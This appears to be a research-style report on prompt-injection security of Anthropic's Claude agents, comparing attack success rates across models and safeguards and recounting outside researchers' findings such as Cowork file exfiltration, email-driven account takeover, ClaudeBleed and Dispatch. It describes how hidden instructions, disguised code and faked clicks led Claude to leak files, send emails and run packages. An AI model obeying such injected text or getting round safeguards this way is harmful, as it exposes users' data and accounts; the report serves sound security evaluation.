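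One defence, MELON, relies on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. It runs the task a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same actions again. Automated attacks got past it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

The human competition had more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants did not know which defences they faced, if any, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset of the challenges where Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the people collectively succeeded every time. A test that relies only on automated attacks can therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

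These percentages are more comparable to Anthropic's per-scenario rates than to its per-attempt rates, since the attacker had many tries at each task. Nasr and colleagues also warned against using the percentages to rank the defences, because they tested different defences on different tasks. The 12 defences did not include the safeguards in Anthropic's browser products. Still, the study shows that a rate near zero on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of security, since the defences with the lowest reported rates were often among the easiest to break.

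Anthropic cites the study in its system cards and warns that static tests can give a false sense of security, but its own tests are adaptive to different degrees. For computer use, the automated attacker optimises its attacks directly on the test scenarios. For programming tasks, the attacker trained against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones.

Professional red-teamers developed the attacks in the 129 browser scenarios by working against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used the same attacks on other models. For those other models, the test is a fixed set of strong attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that these attacks might miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

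Strong attacks often carry over from one model to another. Without safeguards and with extended reasoning, the browser attacks succeeded in 40.0% of attempts against Opus 4.7 and in 50.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they were not designed for. But a near-zero score for a newer model does not show what the red-teamers would have found if they had spent the same effort on that model.

Anthropic has begun to fill this gap with live contests. For Opus 4.8, it held a one-week bug bounty with Gray Swan, in which experts won prizes for attacking the current models directly. The contest covered 12 scenarios, and the experts didn't know which model they faced. Anthropic tested the Claude models without the extra protections in its products. It was still setting up a similar contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's system card in July 2026.

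### One model, three results

Anthropic has published three sets of browser results for the same model, Opus 4.5. Each set includes a result with the safeguards Anthropic had in November 2025.

| Published | Attacks | Success without safeguards | Success with November 2025 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Automated, combining known techniques; 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
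| February 2026 | Automated, in 389 newer and more varied scenarios; 10 attempts each | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7% |

All of these rates measure the share of individual attempts that succeeded, so the 1.4% is not the chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts. Each result in the November chart rested on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% represents between 30 and 45 successful attacks. Anthropic did not report how many environments these attacks came from. They could all have come from one badly exposed environment or from many slightly exposed ones, and the implications for users would be quite different. In February, Anthropic published both the per-attempt rate and the share of scenarios that attackers broke, which was about 1% with the November safeguards.

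Anthropic ran the November test without extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting. It used the setting in August because Fable 5, one of the models compared, cannot run without it. Anthropic also replaced the grader, the system that decides whether an attack succeeded. The November grader was another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic warned that it might count some failed attacks as successes. The August grader was more capable, and staff reviewed the successful attacks by hand.

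The most plausible cause of the jump from 1.4% to 16.7% is a difference in the attacks. The changes to the grader and to extended thinking are unlikely to explain it. A grader with fewer false positives should lower the rate. Extended thinking made only a small difference to Opus 4.5 in the February test, where 6.4% of attempts succeeded with it and 5.1% without it, before safeguards.

The effect of the safeguards supports this. Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the safeguards stopped more than four-fifths in November but only about one in 20 when the red-teamers attacked. The detectors had learned to recognise known techniques, and skilled people found other ones, much as Nasr and colleagues would have predicted.

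Anthropic chose the later attacks for their quality, and a typical attack on the open web may be much cruder, so the 16.7% isn't the true rate either. It measures how often carefully developed attacks from experts succeeded, whereas the 1.4% came from testing against an automated attacker using known methods. Customers need to know what kind of attack a percentage covers before they can use it.

In tests of computer use in November 2025, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no safeguards. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan to build a stronger automated attacker. Against the same model in the same setting, the new attacker succeeded in 28.0% of single attempts and broke 78.6% of the scenarios within 200 attempts.

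Anthropic tends to replace a test once its models score close to zero on it, because the test can no longer show whether a new model is better. This is reasonable, but a series of published rates may therefore mix results from several tests. The safest comparison is between models tested against the same attacks under the same conditions. Anthropic makes this possible when it runs an older model through the new test, as it did with Opus 4.5.

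### Why Anthropic calls its attacker "permissive"

In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic calls the assumptions behind its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive". The attacker can develop attacks on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they do not know exactly how the victim has set up the agent and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The computer-use tests are also simpler than real work, and the agent can always find the injected text. Anthropic therefore expected success rates in real use to be lower than those it reported for Opus 4.6.

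An open challenge in 2026 gives this some support. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal secrets. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The volume of messages also led Google to suspend the account, which illustrates how conspicuous repeated attempts can be.

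However, the challenge tested only one setting, with one kind of target and an assistant explicitly instructed never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. Because successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios, 6,000 failures in one scenario are weak evidence about the others. Opus 4.6 could be very hard to trick by email and still be vulnerable when it operates a computer through screenshots.

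Real attackers also have some of the advantages that Anthropic calls permissive. Anyone can subscribe to a consumer product such as Claude in Chrome and practise on their own account, where no victim will notice failed attempts. They will not know the victim's exact task or settings, but they can learn how the model and its safeguards behave and save the best attack for later. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, as is usual in computer security.

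How much a published rate overstates the danger therefore depends on the attacker. Most people who plant hidden instructions will not spend weeks refining them, so Anthropic's adaptive tests probably overstate the risk from their attacks. The rates are not an upper limit for an attacker who has chosen a valuable target and has time to prepare. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 system card that determined attackers with enough time to work on specific weaknesses would probably succeed more often than its results suggested.

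## What do the safeguards do, and how far have the rates fallen?

Anthropic tries to make a hijack less likely by training the model to resist injections and by adding detectors that check what the agent reads and does. It also restricts the websites, files and accounts the agent can reach, which limits the damage when a hijack succeeds. Training and detectors are probabilistic and will always miss some attacks, so Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that they are not enough on their own.

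### Training the model

Anthropic trains the model on simulated prompt injections. By August 2026 it was taking them from a growing library of attacks, which came from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and detectors.

A larger library does not guarantee that each new model will resist attacks better than the last. In a browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and 29.7% against its successor, Mythos 5. Mythos is Anthropic's most capable line of models, and access to it is restricted.

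### Probes on incoming content

An agent gets outside content by making tool calls. When it makes a call to open an email, for instance, the surrounding software returns the text as a "tool result". A probe scans this result for likely injections before the model acts on it. If it finds one, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. In November 2025 Anthropic said its detectors look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of a page's interface, among other things.

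A model that receives the warning may still follow the attacker's instructions. Probes can also miss attacks unlike those they were trained on, as the August 2026 retest of Opus 4.5 showed. More sensitive probes would catch more attacks but interrupt more legitimate work, and every scan takes time.

Checking the source of the content is not enough, because a connector that a company has inspected may still fetch a document written by a stranger. An injection can also get into an agent's saved notes, which the agent reloads at the start of every session. Anthropic expects that scanning at startup will need to become more common.

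### A classifier on outgoing actions

Auto mode uses both the probes and the classifier that checks each action, such as opening a new website or typing into a page, against the user's request. If the user only wanted draft replies but a hidden instruction gets Claude to try to forward confidential emails, the classifier can block the forwarding even if the probes missed the instruction.

It is less useful against a harmful action that looks like part of the job, such as paying a false invoice along with the real ones.

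Anthropic reported that auto mode in Claude Code catches about 83% of "overeager behaviors" before they happen. In these, the agent does something the user didn't ask for, without any attacker involved, so the roughly 17% that auto mode misses is not the share of prompt injections that get through. The figure is still relevant because auto mode's classifier makes a similar judgement in both cases about whether an action goes beyond the request. Injected actions may be easier to spot when they are unrelated to the task, but an attacker can try to make them look routine.

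### Why the layers need to fail independently

An attack has to get past both the probe and the classifier. The chance of that is

P(both miss) = P(probe misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the probe missed)

Suppose the probe and the classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with the probe alone.

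In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic argues that the layers fail independently because one inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions. This is a good reason to expect their failures to differ, since rewording an instruction to fool the probe does not make the resulting action look more like what the user wanted. But it does not make the failures fully independent, because a request to send a contract to a colleague can look normal both as text in an email and as an action. An attacker who adapts will also look for attacks that beat both layers, so multiplying their miss rates for ordinary attacks does not give a reliable combined rate.

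Anthropic's results for auto mode cover the two layers together, so they do not show how often both fail on the same attack. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026) reported that a targeted attack defeated both layers, with success rates of 60% to 80% in a small sample. However, all 720 attacks that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs failed against the same model in auto mode.

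### Limits on what the agent can reach

Site permissions, blocked categories and administrators' lists of approved domains keep the agent away from some hostile content. They also limit where it can enter data or spend money.

These controls apply to whole sites, but a trusted site can contain text from strangers. A user who lets Claude open a webmail account exposes Claude to anyone who can email that account. An approved site can also be a route for sending data out, as a flaw in Cowork showed soon after launch.

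Other limits apply to files, passwords and network connections. In Cowork, the code Claude writes runs in a virtual machine that can see only the folders the user has chosen. The user's login credentials stay outside the machine, so code inside it cannot read them, even if an injection tricks Claude into trying. Cowork can also make a folder read-only or allow changes but not deletions. Anthropic originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, but any failure at startup made Cowork unusable, so it moved the part that talks to the user outside and kept the code inside.

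This isolation also prevents companies' security software from monitoring what happens inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve activity logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Limits on access are especially important when the malicious instruction comes through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt with a harmful step hidden among ordinary ones. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of those runs. Anthropic's detectors judge actions by what the user wants, and the user had supplied this instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped the theft.

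A browser agent is harder to isolate in this way because people want it to use the accounts they are logged in to. The Chrome extension therefore depends more on training, probes and the classifier than an agent that works in a closed folder does.

### What improved between August and November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic tested four models with no safeguards, with the safeguards from the August launch, and with the new ones. All three tests used the same automated attacker.

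| Model | No safeguards | August 2025 safeguards | November 2025 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the safeguards. Switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 without the new safeguards would have reduced the rate from 10.7% to 7.6%, while adding the new safeguards to Sonnet 4 reduced it to 2.0%. Switching from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 made no difference in this test.

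The August safeguards look much weaker in the November test than in the launch test, where they stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. In November they stopped less than a quarter of these attacks against Sonnet 4 and about one in 20 against Opus 4.5. The November safeguards stopped at least 80% against every model.

### Browser results in 2026

The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 compares four models on the 129 browser scenarios with attacks from professional red-teamers. The table shows the results with extended thinking. The figure in brackets is the number of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

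| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71) | 0% (0) |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9) | 0% (0) |

Opus 5 resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8 even without safeguards. The cheaper Sonnet 5 did better still, while Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. With auto mode on, the differences almost disappeared. Anthropic made about 9,000 attempts against these models in auto mode, including the runs without extended thinking, and two succeeded, both against Opus 4.8.

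This is strong evidence that auto mode stops attacks of this kind. However, the red-teamers developed the attacks before Anthropic built the updated safeguards, so they could not tailor the attacks to those safeguards. Also, even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, finding no successes would only show, with 95% confidence, that the same attacks work in at most about 2.3% of tasks.

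In August, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.3% for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added protections against misuse that allow Anthropic to offer it to the public. If the test again had about 1,290 attempts, about four attacks succeeded, which is few enough that the difference from Mythos 5's zero could be due to chance.

Some customers use probes without auto mode, a setup the July table leaves out. Cowork always runs the probes, so the "without safeguards" results apply to none of its users, and the auto mode results do not apply to people who approve actions themselves. The card gives no separate browser result for Opus 5 with probes alone.

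### Why Opus 4.8 has two safeguarded rates

Anthropic published a browser rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards in May 2026 and 0.08% in July. The model and the attacks were the same, but Anthropic had changed the safeguards.

The system card for Mythos 5, published between the two, explains the change. Anthropic found that 6.5% of attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 with the safeguards then in its products. In response, it developed updated safeguards, which reduced the rate to zero, and planned to introduce them across its products. It also tested the updated safeguards on older models, and the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.08%. The July card gives these same results for both models under the name auto mode, so the updated safeguards were probably auto mode.

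For Opus 4.8, the drop from 0.5% to 0.08% means that about 1,290 attacks produced one success instead of six or seven. Without extended thinking, the number rose from none to one. These differences are too small to show how much the update helped Opus 4.8. The evidence from weaker models is much clearer. Against Mythos 5, more than 80 attacks succeeded with the old safeguards and none with the new ones. Against Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.16%.

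### Steps backwards

Opus 4.8 was less resistant to attacks than Opus 4.7 in programming tasks, and VentureBeat noted that Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking and 17.44% without it. Probes reduced these rates to 2.09% and 4.11%, respectively.

A separate Gray Swan benchmark for agents that use tools showed the same pattern. Attackers succeeded within 100 attempts about 5% to 6% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on the browser test, perhaps partly because the red-teamers had designed those attacks to beat Opus 4.7.

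The effect of extended thinking on Opus 4.8 also varied by task. It more than halved the attack success rate in programming tasks but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser, before safeguards. A single figure therefore can't describe how resistant a model is, and a feature that protects programmers may put people who browse with the same model at greater risk.

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 despite the setback. Because the company had disclosed the setback, programmers could choose to keep the older model or restrict the agent more tightly. Those who upgraded had to rely more on the probes, and even with the probes on, the attacker succeeded in 15 of the 40 programming scenarios within 200 attempts at each. Two months later, the rate without safeguards fell to 0.56% with Opus 5.

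The Mythos 5 card is less clear about a similar problem. Anthropic described the Mythos models as its most resilient and Fable 5 as its "most robust generally-available model". The results for programming, computer use and tool use support the comparison with Opus 4.8. But in the browser, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8 with the safeguards then in use. Anthropic included both rates in the card, but a customer who read only the summary could have chosen the wrong model for browsing.

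### Programming and computer use

Some attacks still succeed outside the browser. Anthropic tested 40 programming scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. The results below are for models with extended thinking, and the only safeguards are probes. The number in brackets is how many scenarios were broken with probes on.

| Model | Programming, no safeguards | Programming, probes | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes |
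|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 7.14% | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 0.82% | 0.46% (3 of 14) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 2.25% | 1.46% (4 of 14) |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 0.54% | 0.25% (1 of 14) |

For Opus 5 with probes, about 14 of 8,000 attempts succeeded in programming and seven of 2,800 in computer use.

Probes helped less with computer use than with programming. For Opus 4.8, they stopped about 70% of the programming attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 28% of those in computer use. They made almost no difference for Mythos 5 in programming. The number of broken scenarios there rose from eight to 11, but Anthropic found that this rise was not statistically significant.

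Sonnet 5 did best in the browser and in programming but was clearly weaker than Opus 5 at computer use. Turning off extended thinking raised its computer-use rate to 6.04% without safeguards and 3.82% with probes. Someone choosing a model for an agent should therefore look at results for the agent's task and settings.

In computer use without safeguards, the share of single attack attempts that succeeded also fell, from the 17.8% that VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 0.54% for Opus 5 in July. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more reliable because Anthropic ran both on the same test, while the attacker used on Opus 4.6 may have been different.

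### The newest models

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and reported in the system card that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every published prompt injection test. But Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) calls this a regression from both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and praises Anthropic for disclosing it in the card's executive summary. The site found no figure for the size of the change.

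A user might paste in an email and ask for a summary without noticing that the email contains an instruction to the model. If Claude fetched the email itself, the text would arrive as a tool result, which marks it as outside content and allows a probe to scan it. Pasted text arrives as part of the user's message, so the model has to use the wording to distinguish the request from the material to summarise. Anthropic said it had introduced measures to reduce this risk.

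Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model resists prompt injection better than Opus 5 does. This is true for attacks in web pages and other tool results, but not for attacks in pasted text.

Anthropic's cheapest line also improved with the release of Haiku 5.5 in October, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the newest Fable model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. The 0.3% rate applies to Fable 5 and is weak evidence about Fable 5.2, since resistance has both risen and fallen from one version to the next.

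### Who gets the protection

The lowest rates apply only to people who use Anthropic's own products with the safeguards on. Many other companies build agents on Claude through Anthropic's API. Their agents benefit from the model's training, but VentureBeat pointed out that the API does not include the safeguards behind the 0.5% browser rate for Opus 4.8. The 31.5% rate was more relevant for a company that built a browser agent on that model and added no protection of its own.

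Such a company can add its own detectors, check actions before they run, and limit the agent's access to data and websites. Anthropic's figures do not show how well those measures work. Even the rate without safeguards is only a rough guide, because Anthropic measured it in Cowork, and another company's agent will have different instructions, tools and permissions. VentureBeat advised buyers to get written confirmation of which published rate applies to their setup and to run their own injection tests before using an agent.

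## Which flaws did outsiders find after release, and how did Anthropic respond?

Outside researchers have attacked Anthropic's agents since the first one came out. They usually look for one attack that works and show what an attacker would gain from it. Their findings help locate vulnerabilities but are little help in estimating how often attacks succeed. In several serious cases, the vulnerability was in the software around the model.

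Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024. Three days later, *ZombAIs* (Willison, 2024) described how the security researcher Johann Rehberger had used it to take over the computer it was running on. Rehberger wrote a web page that asked the agent to download a program and run it. Claude did both, and worked out for itself an extra step needed to run the file. The program then connected the computer to the kind of server criminals use to send commands to infected machines.

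Anthropic's documentation had warned that this could happen, but Willison still found it "somewhat jarring" how easily the attack worked. Rehberger had demonstrated the general weakness Anthropic disclosed, so there was no separate bug to fix. The best protection was the one Anthropic already recommended, a virtual machine with little of value on it.

### The file theft in Claude Cowork

Eleven weeks before it released Cowork, Anthropic learned of a flaw that would later affect the product. Claude's chat product can analyse files by running code in an isolated environment that blocks most of the internet. One of the few addresses the environment allows is Anthropic's API, which accepts file uploads. Rehberger found that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude gather the user's data and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker could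 also get the user's past conversations, because Claude's new memory feature saved them.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. Anthropic closed the report, saying the flaw was a model safety issue and not a security vulnerability. Rehberger then published the attack on his blog, Embrace The Red, in a post titled *Claude Pirate*. According to a 30 October update to the post, Anthropic had since confirmed that researchers could report data theft of this kind and that it should not have closed the case.

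Anthropic had accepted the report, but the route stayed open. On 12 January 2026 the company released Cowork, which ran code in the same kind of environment. The security firm PromptArmor published a demonstration two days later, according to Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026).

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack on a user who connects a folder of confidential property documents. The user uploads a file from the internet that is supposed to help Claude analyse the documents, but it contains hidden instructions. Claude follows them and sends a loan estimate from the folder to the attacker's account, and Cowork never asks for approval. The attacker can then ask Claude questions about the stolen document, which contains financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

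The demonstration used Claude Haiku, the cheapest model line. In a separate test, PromptArmor got Opus 4.5 to send out customer records by the same route. Opus 4.5 was better at resisting injections, but no other safeguard blocked the ones that worked. The instructions could also have come from a connector or from a web page that Claude read through the Chrome extension.

PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw in the chat product but had not fixed it. PromptArmor published the attack because Anthropic had left users to protect themselves, advising them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to let Cowork organise their desktops.

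Anthropic explained its error later in 2026, in its account of how it contains Claude. Cowork's network filter allowed any request to an address on its approved list. The list had to include Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without it, but the filter did not check whose account a request was for. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything a program can do there, which in this case included uploading files to a stranger's account.

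Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a program inside Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The program passes on only requests that carry the credential issued to that machine, so an upload using an attacker's credential fails. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer. Unlike training or a probe, the check doesn't depend on how the attacker words the instructions. Claude may still obey them, but it can no longer send the files out this way.

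Anthropic describes the flaw under the heading "Risk we missed". That fits the original design mistake but not the launch, because when Cowork came out, Rehberger's report was 79 days old and Anthropic had known for 74 days that it should not have closed the report. Anthropic credits "a third-party disclosure" without naming Rehberger or PromptArmor, and does not mention the October report. It also gives no date for the fix, so outsiders cannot tell how long Cowork users were exposed.

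Anthropic may have released Cowork knowing it had the same flaw, or the people who built Cowork may not have realised that a report about the chat product also applied to theirs. The published record does not show which. Either way, the reported flaw was fixable, and the fix came only after the launch.

### Account takeover through one email

While the file-theft flaw was still open, Zenity Labs, another security company, sent Anthropic two reports about the Chrome extension. Its *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that starts with an email containing hidden instructions. When the victim asks Claude to summarise recent emails, Claude reads the message and runs the attacker's code in the victim's logged-in browser. The code copies the inbox to the attacker, and Claude delivers the summary as usual.

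The researchers then shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with the attacker, who would keep access even if the victim changed passwords. Many services send login and password-reset codes by email, so control of the inbox also let the researchers take over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The Claude account held past chats and uploaded files, and gave access to whatever services the victim had connected.

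Claude's training made the attacks harder because Claude refused to run code that looked harmful, so the researchers had to disguise the code as a routine task. The extension's permission system helped less. The tool that ran code on web pages did not need approval for the site, so the attack on the inbox worked even when the user had chosen to approve actions. The attack on Google Drive required the victim to approve a plan that included Drive, but the plan looked reasonable.

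Zenity Labs reported the first part of the attack on 27 December 2025 and the account takeovers on 12 January 2026, the day Cowork came out. HackerOne closed the second report a day later as a duplicate of the first. On 27 January Anthropic closed the first report as "informative", a label for reports that a company notes but does not treat as vulnerabilities to fix. It also ruled the second report ineligible for its disclosure programme. According to Zenity Labs, the vulnerabilities still existed when it published its findings.

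Zenity Labs gives no success rate, so the attack may have worked nearly every time or only occasionally. It argues that the problem is not unique to Anthropic. At the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, Zenity showed attacks on Claude in Chrome and four competing products, including ChatGPT Atlas and Gemini in Chrome. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough for an attack, without a click from the victim.

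LayerX, a browser security firm, found another attack that worked across products. The attack led browser agents to act as if they were playing a game in which the next level was handing over the user's passwords. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reported that it worked on all six agents the researchers tried, including Claude's Chrome extension.

### Other browser extensions that could steer Claude

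Zenity's attack relied on Claude obeying a stranger's text. Other researchers found ways to send Claude instructions that appeared to come from the user. Claude in Chrome takes some of its instructions from pages on Anthropic's site, claude.ai, so anyone who can run code on those pages may be able to give it instructions as if they were the user.

The security firm Koi reported the earliest of these flaws on 26 December 2025. Claude's Chrome extension accepted messages from too many of Anthropic's web addresses, and code running at one of them could send Claude instructions as though the victim had typed them. An attacker could exploit this from an ordinary website. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reported that Anthropic confirmed the problem within 24 hours. Anthropic released a fix on 15 January 2026, 20 days after Koi's report, that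 restricted which addresses the extension trusted.

The stricter check did not protect against other extensions in the same browser. Many extensions, such as ad blockers, can run code on the pages a user visits, and on claude.ai that code appears to come from Anthropic. LayerX found that any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude instructions, a flaw that became known as ClaudeBleed.

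LayerX used this to share a confidential Google Drive file with an outsider, copy code from a private repository and send emails in the user's name. In one test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. Claude's requests for confirmation did not prevent this, because the other extension could answer them. Claude refused to share some company files with outsiders until LayerX changed the labels on the page to make the sharing button look harmless.

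LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that someone had already reported it and that the next release would remove the faulty code. LayerX found that the new version, released on 6 May, still contained the faulty code but added an approval step. The step had no effect if the user had let Claude act without asking, and an attacker could start a session in that mode even if the user had not chosen it. For *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*, CyberScoop asked Anthropic about the research and the fix but got no response.

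Anthropic's May changes also limited other extensions to starting nine tasks that Anthropic had written, so an attacker could no longer give Claude arbitrary instructions. But three of the nine had Claude read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

Manifold Security reported on 21 May that another extension could still start these tasks by faking the user's click. The Hacker News (2026) explained that Claude's extension did not check whether a click came from a person or a program. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic mode, and said one line of code would fix it.

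Manifold also found that a setting in the side panel's web address could turn off permission checks. Only Claude's extension could create such an address, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit it. Anthropic closed this report as informative because the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

Anthropic closed the report about fake clicks as a duplicate of ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Before 9 June, it marked its internal report on that fix as resolved. Manifold then checked the version released on 7 July, eight releases after the one it had reported on, and found the vulnerable code unchanged. The Hacker News unpacked the same version and confirmed that both flaws remained. As of 14 July, it had found no patch and no public response from Anthropic.

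The remaining problem, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), was that Anthropic had changed which requests another extension could send to Claude, but not who could send them. Udinmwen's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026) also reported the complaint that the flaw remained after several warnings to Anthropic.

In September, the security company Forever Security published an attack called BragJack that worked on five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported that a malicious extension with two common permissions could take control of Claude and use it to act for the attacker. The extension could not use Claude to read files on the computer or turn on the camera, but it could read files through Perplexity's Comet browser and turn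 on the camera through Chrome's built-in assistant.

Forever Security said Anthropic paid it $600 for the finding. Microsoft paid $5,000 for a flaw in Edge that gave an attacker the same kind of control, and fixed it on 2 July. Companies set their own bounty rules, so the difference is weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic took the report.

### From the browser to the whole computer

Gal Weizman, the same researcher at Forever Security, had reported a more dangerous flaw on 14 May involving Dispatch, a feature that lets people send tasks from a phone to the Claude app on their computer. Weizman showed in *ThisBash Escape* that another extension running on claude.ai could also use Dispatch to give orders to an agent that can run commands on the computer itself.

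In his test, a script posing as the user asked Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because it did not recognise the package, but went ahead after a reassuring message from the script. The approval buttons appeared on the web page that the script controlled, so the script clicked them. The package only opened the calculator, but a real attacker could have stolen files or installed a way back into the computer.

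According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the attack requires the user to be signed in to both the website and the desktop app, with Dispatch on and the computer awake. Weizman also warned that an extension on a home computer could reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account, but he did not demonstrate this.

Anthropic accepted the report as valid on 19 May and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally. On 13 October it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. When Weizman published on 4 November, almost six months after his report, the flaw could still be exploited. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic had closed Dispatch to new users but was telling some existing ones on its help page that they could "keep using it for now", without mentioning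 the planned retirement.

Retiring the feature would remove this route, but Weizman argued that the underlying design would remain, because Cowork sessions and a remote-control feature in Claude Code also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. He said the same attack works on both, but has not yet published a test.

### What the attack success rates leave out

Anthropic's published rates cover attacks through hostile content, such as the game that fooled six browser agents. They do not cover faked clicks or messages sent in the user's name, which reach the model looking like genuine requests from the user. Manifold's attack worked whether the user had chosen Opus, Sonnet or Fable, and The Hacker News reported that the bug is in the extension rather than the model.

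Neither probes nor the auto mode classifier is designed to treat the user's own message as a possible attack. An extension could therefore have an attack success rate of zero in Anthropic's browser test and still let another extension take control of Claude.

The Cowork theft and Zenity's account takeover both tricked the model and exploited a gap in the software. Better training would make both attacks less likely to start, but the damage also depended on a network filter that allowed uploads to any account and a tool that could run code without approval for the site.

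Some attacks do not need a deceptive instruction. In August 2026, Willison (2026) wrote about another of Rehberger's attacks on Claude Code. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and that the attack exploited the environment the agent was working in. Willison agreed.

The extension flaws are harder to exploit at scale than flaws that a hostile web page can trigger, because they require a malicious or compromised extension in the victim's browser. Such an extension may already be able to read private pages and act in the user's accounts, which Weizman calls a serious compromise in itself. Claude adds most to the danger when it gives an extension powers that the extension did not already have. ClaudeBleed did this for extensions with no permissions, and Dispatch did it by opening a way from the browser to the rest of the computer.

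Unlike prompt injection, these flaws can also be fixed with ordinary engineering. Anthropic's warning that prompt injection remains unsolved does not explain why the extension still treated a program's click as a person's click two months after the flaw was reported. When Anthropic made the extension generally available on 26 August 2026, it wrote at length about hostile content and published new attack success rates. It did not mention attacks from other extensions, although The Hacker News had confirmed an unfixed flaw of that kind six weeks earlier.

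### Anthropic's record on reported flaws

The table covers the main cases with known report dates.

| Flaw | Reported | Anthropic's decision on the report | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
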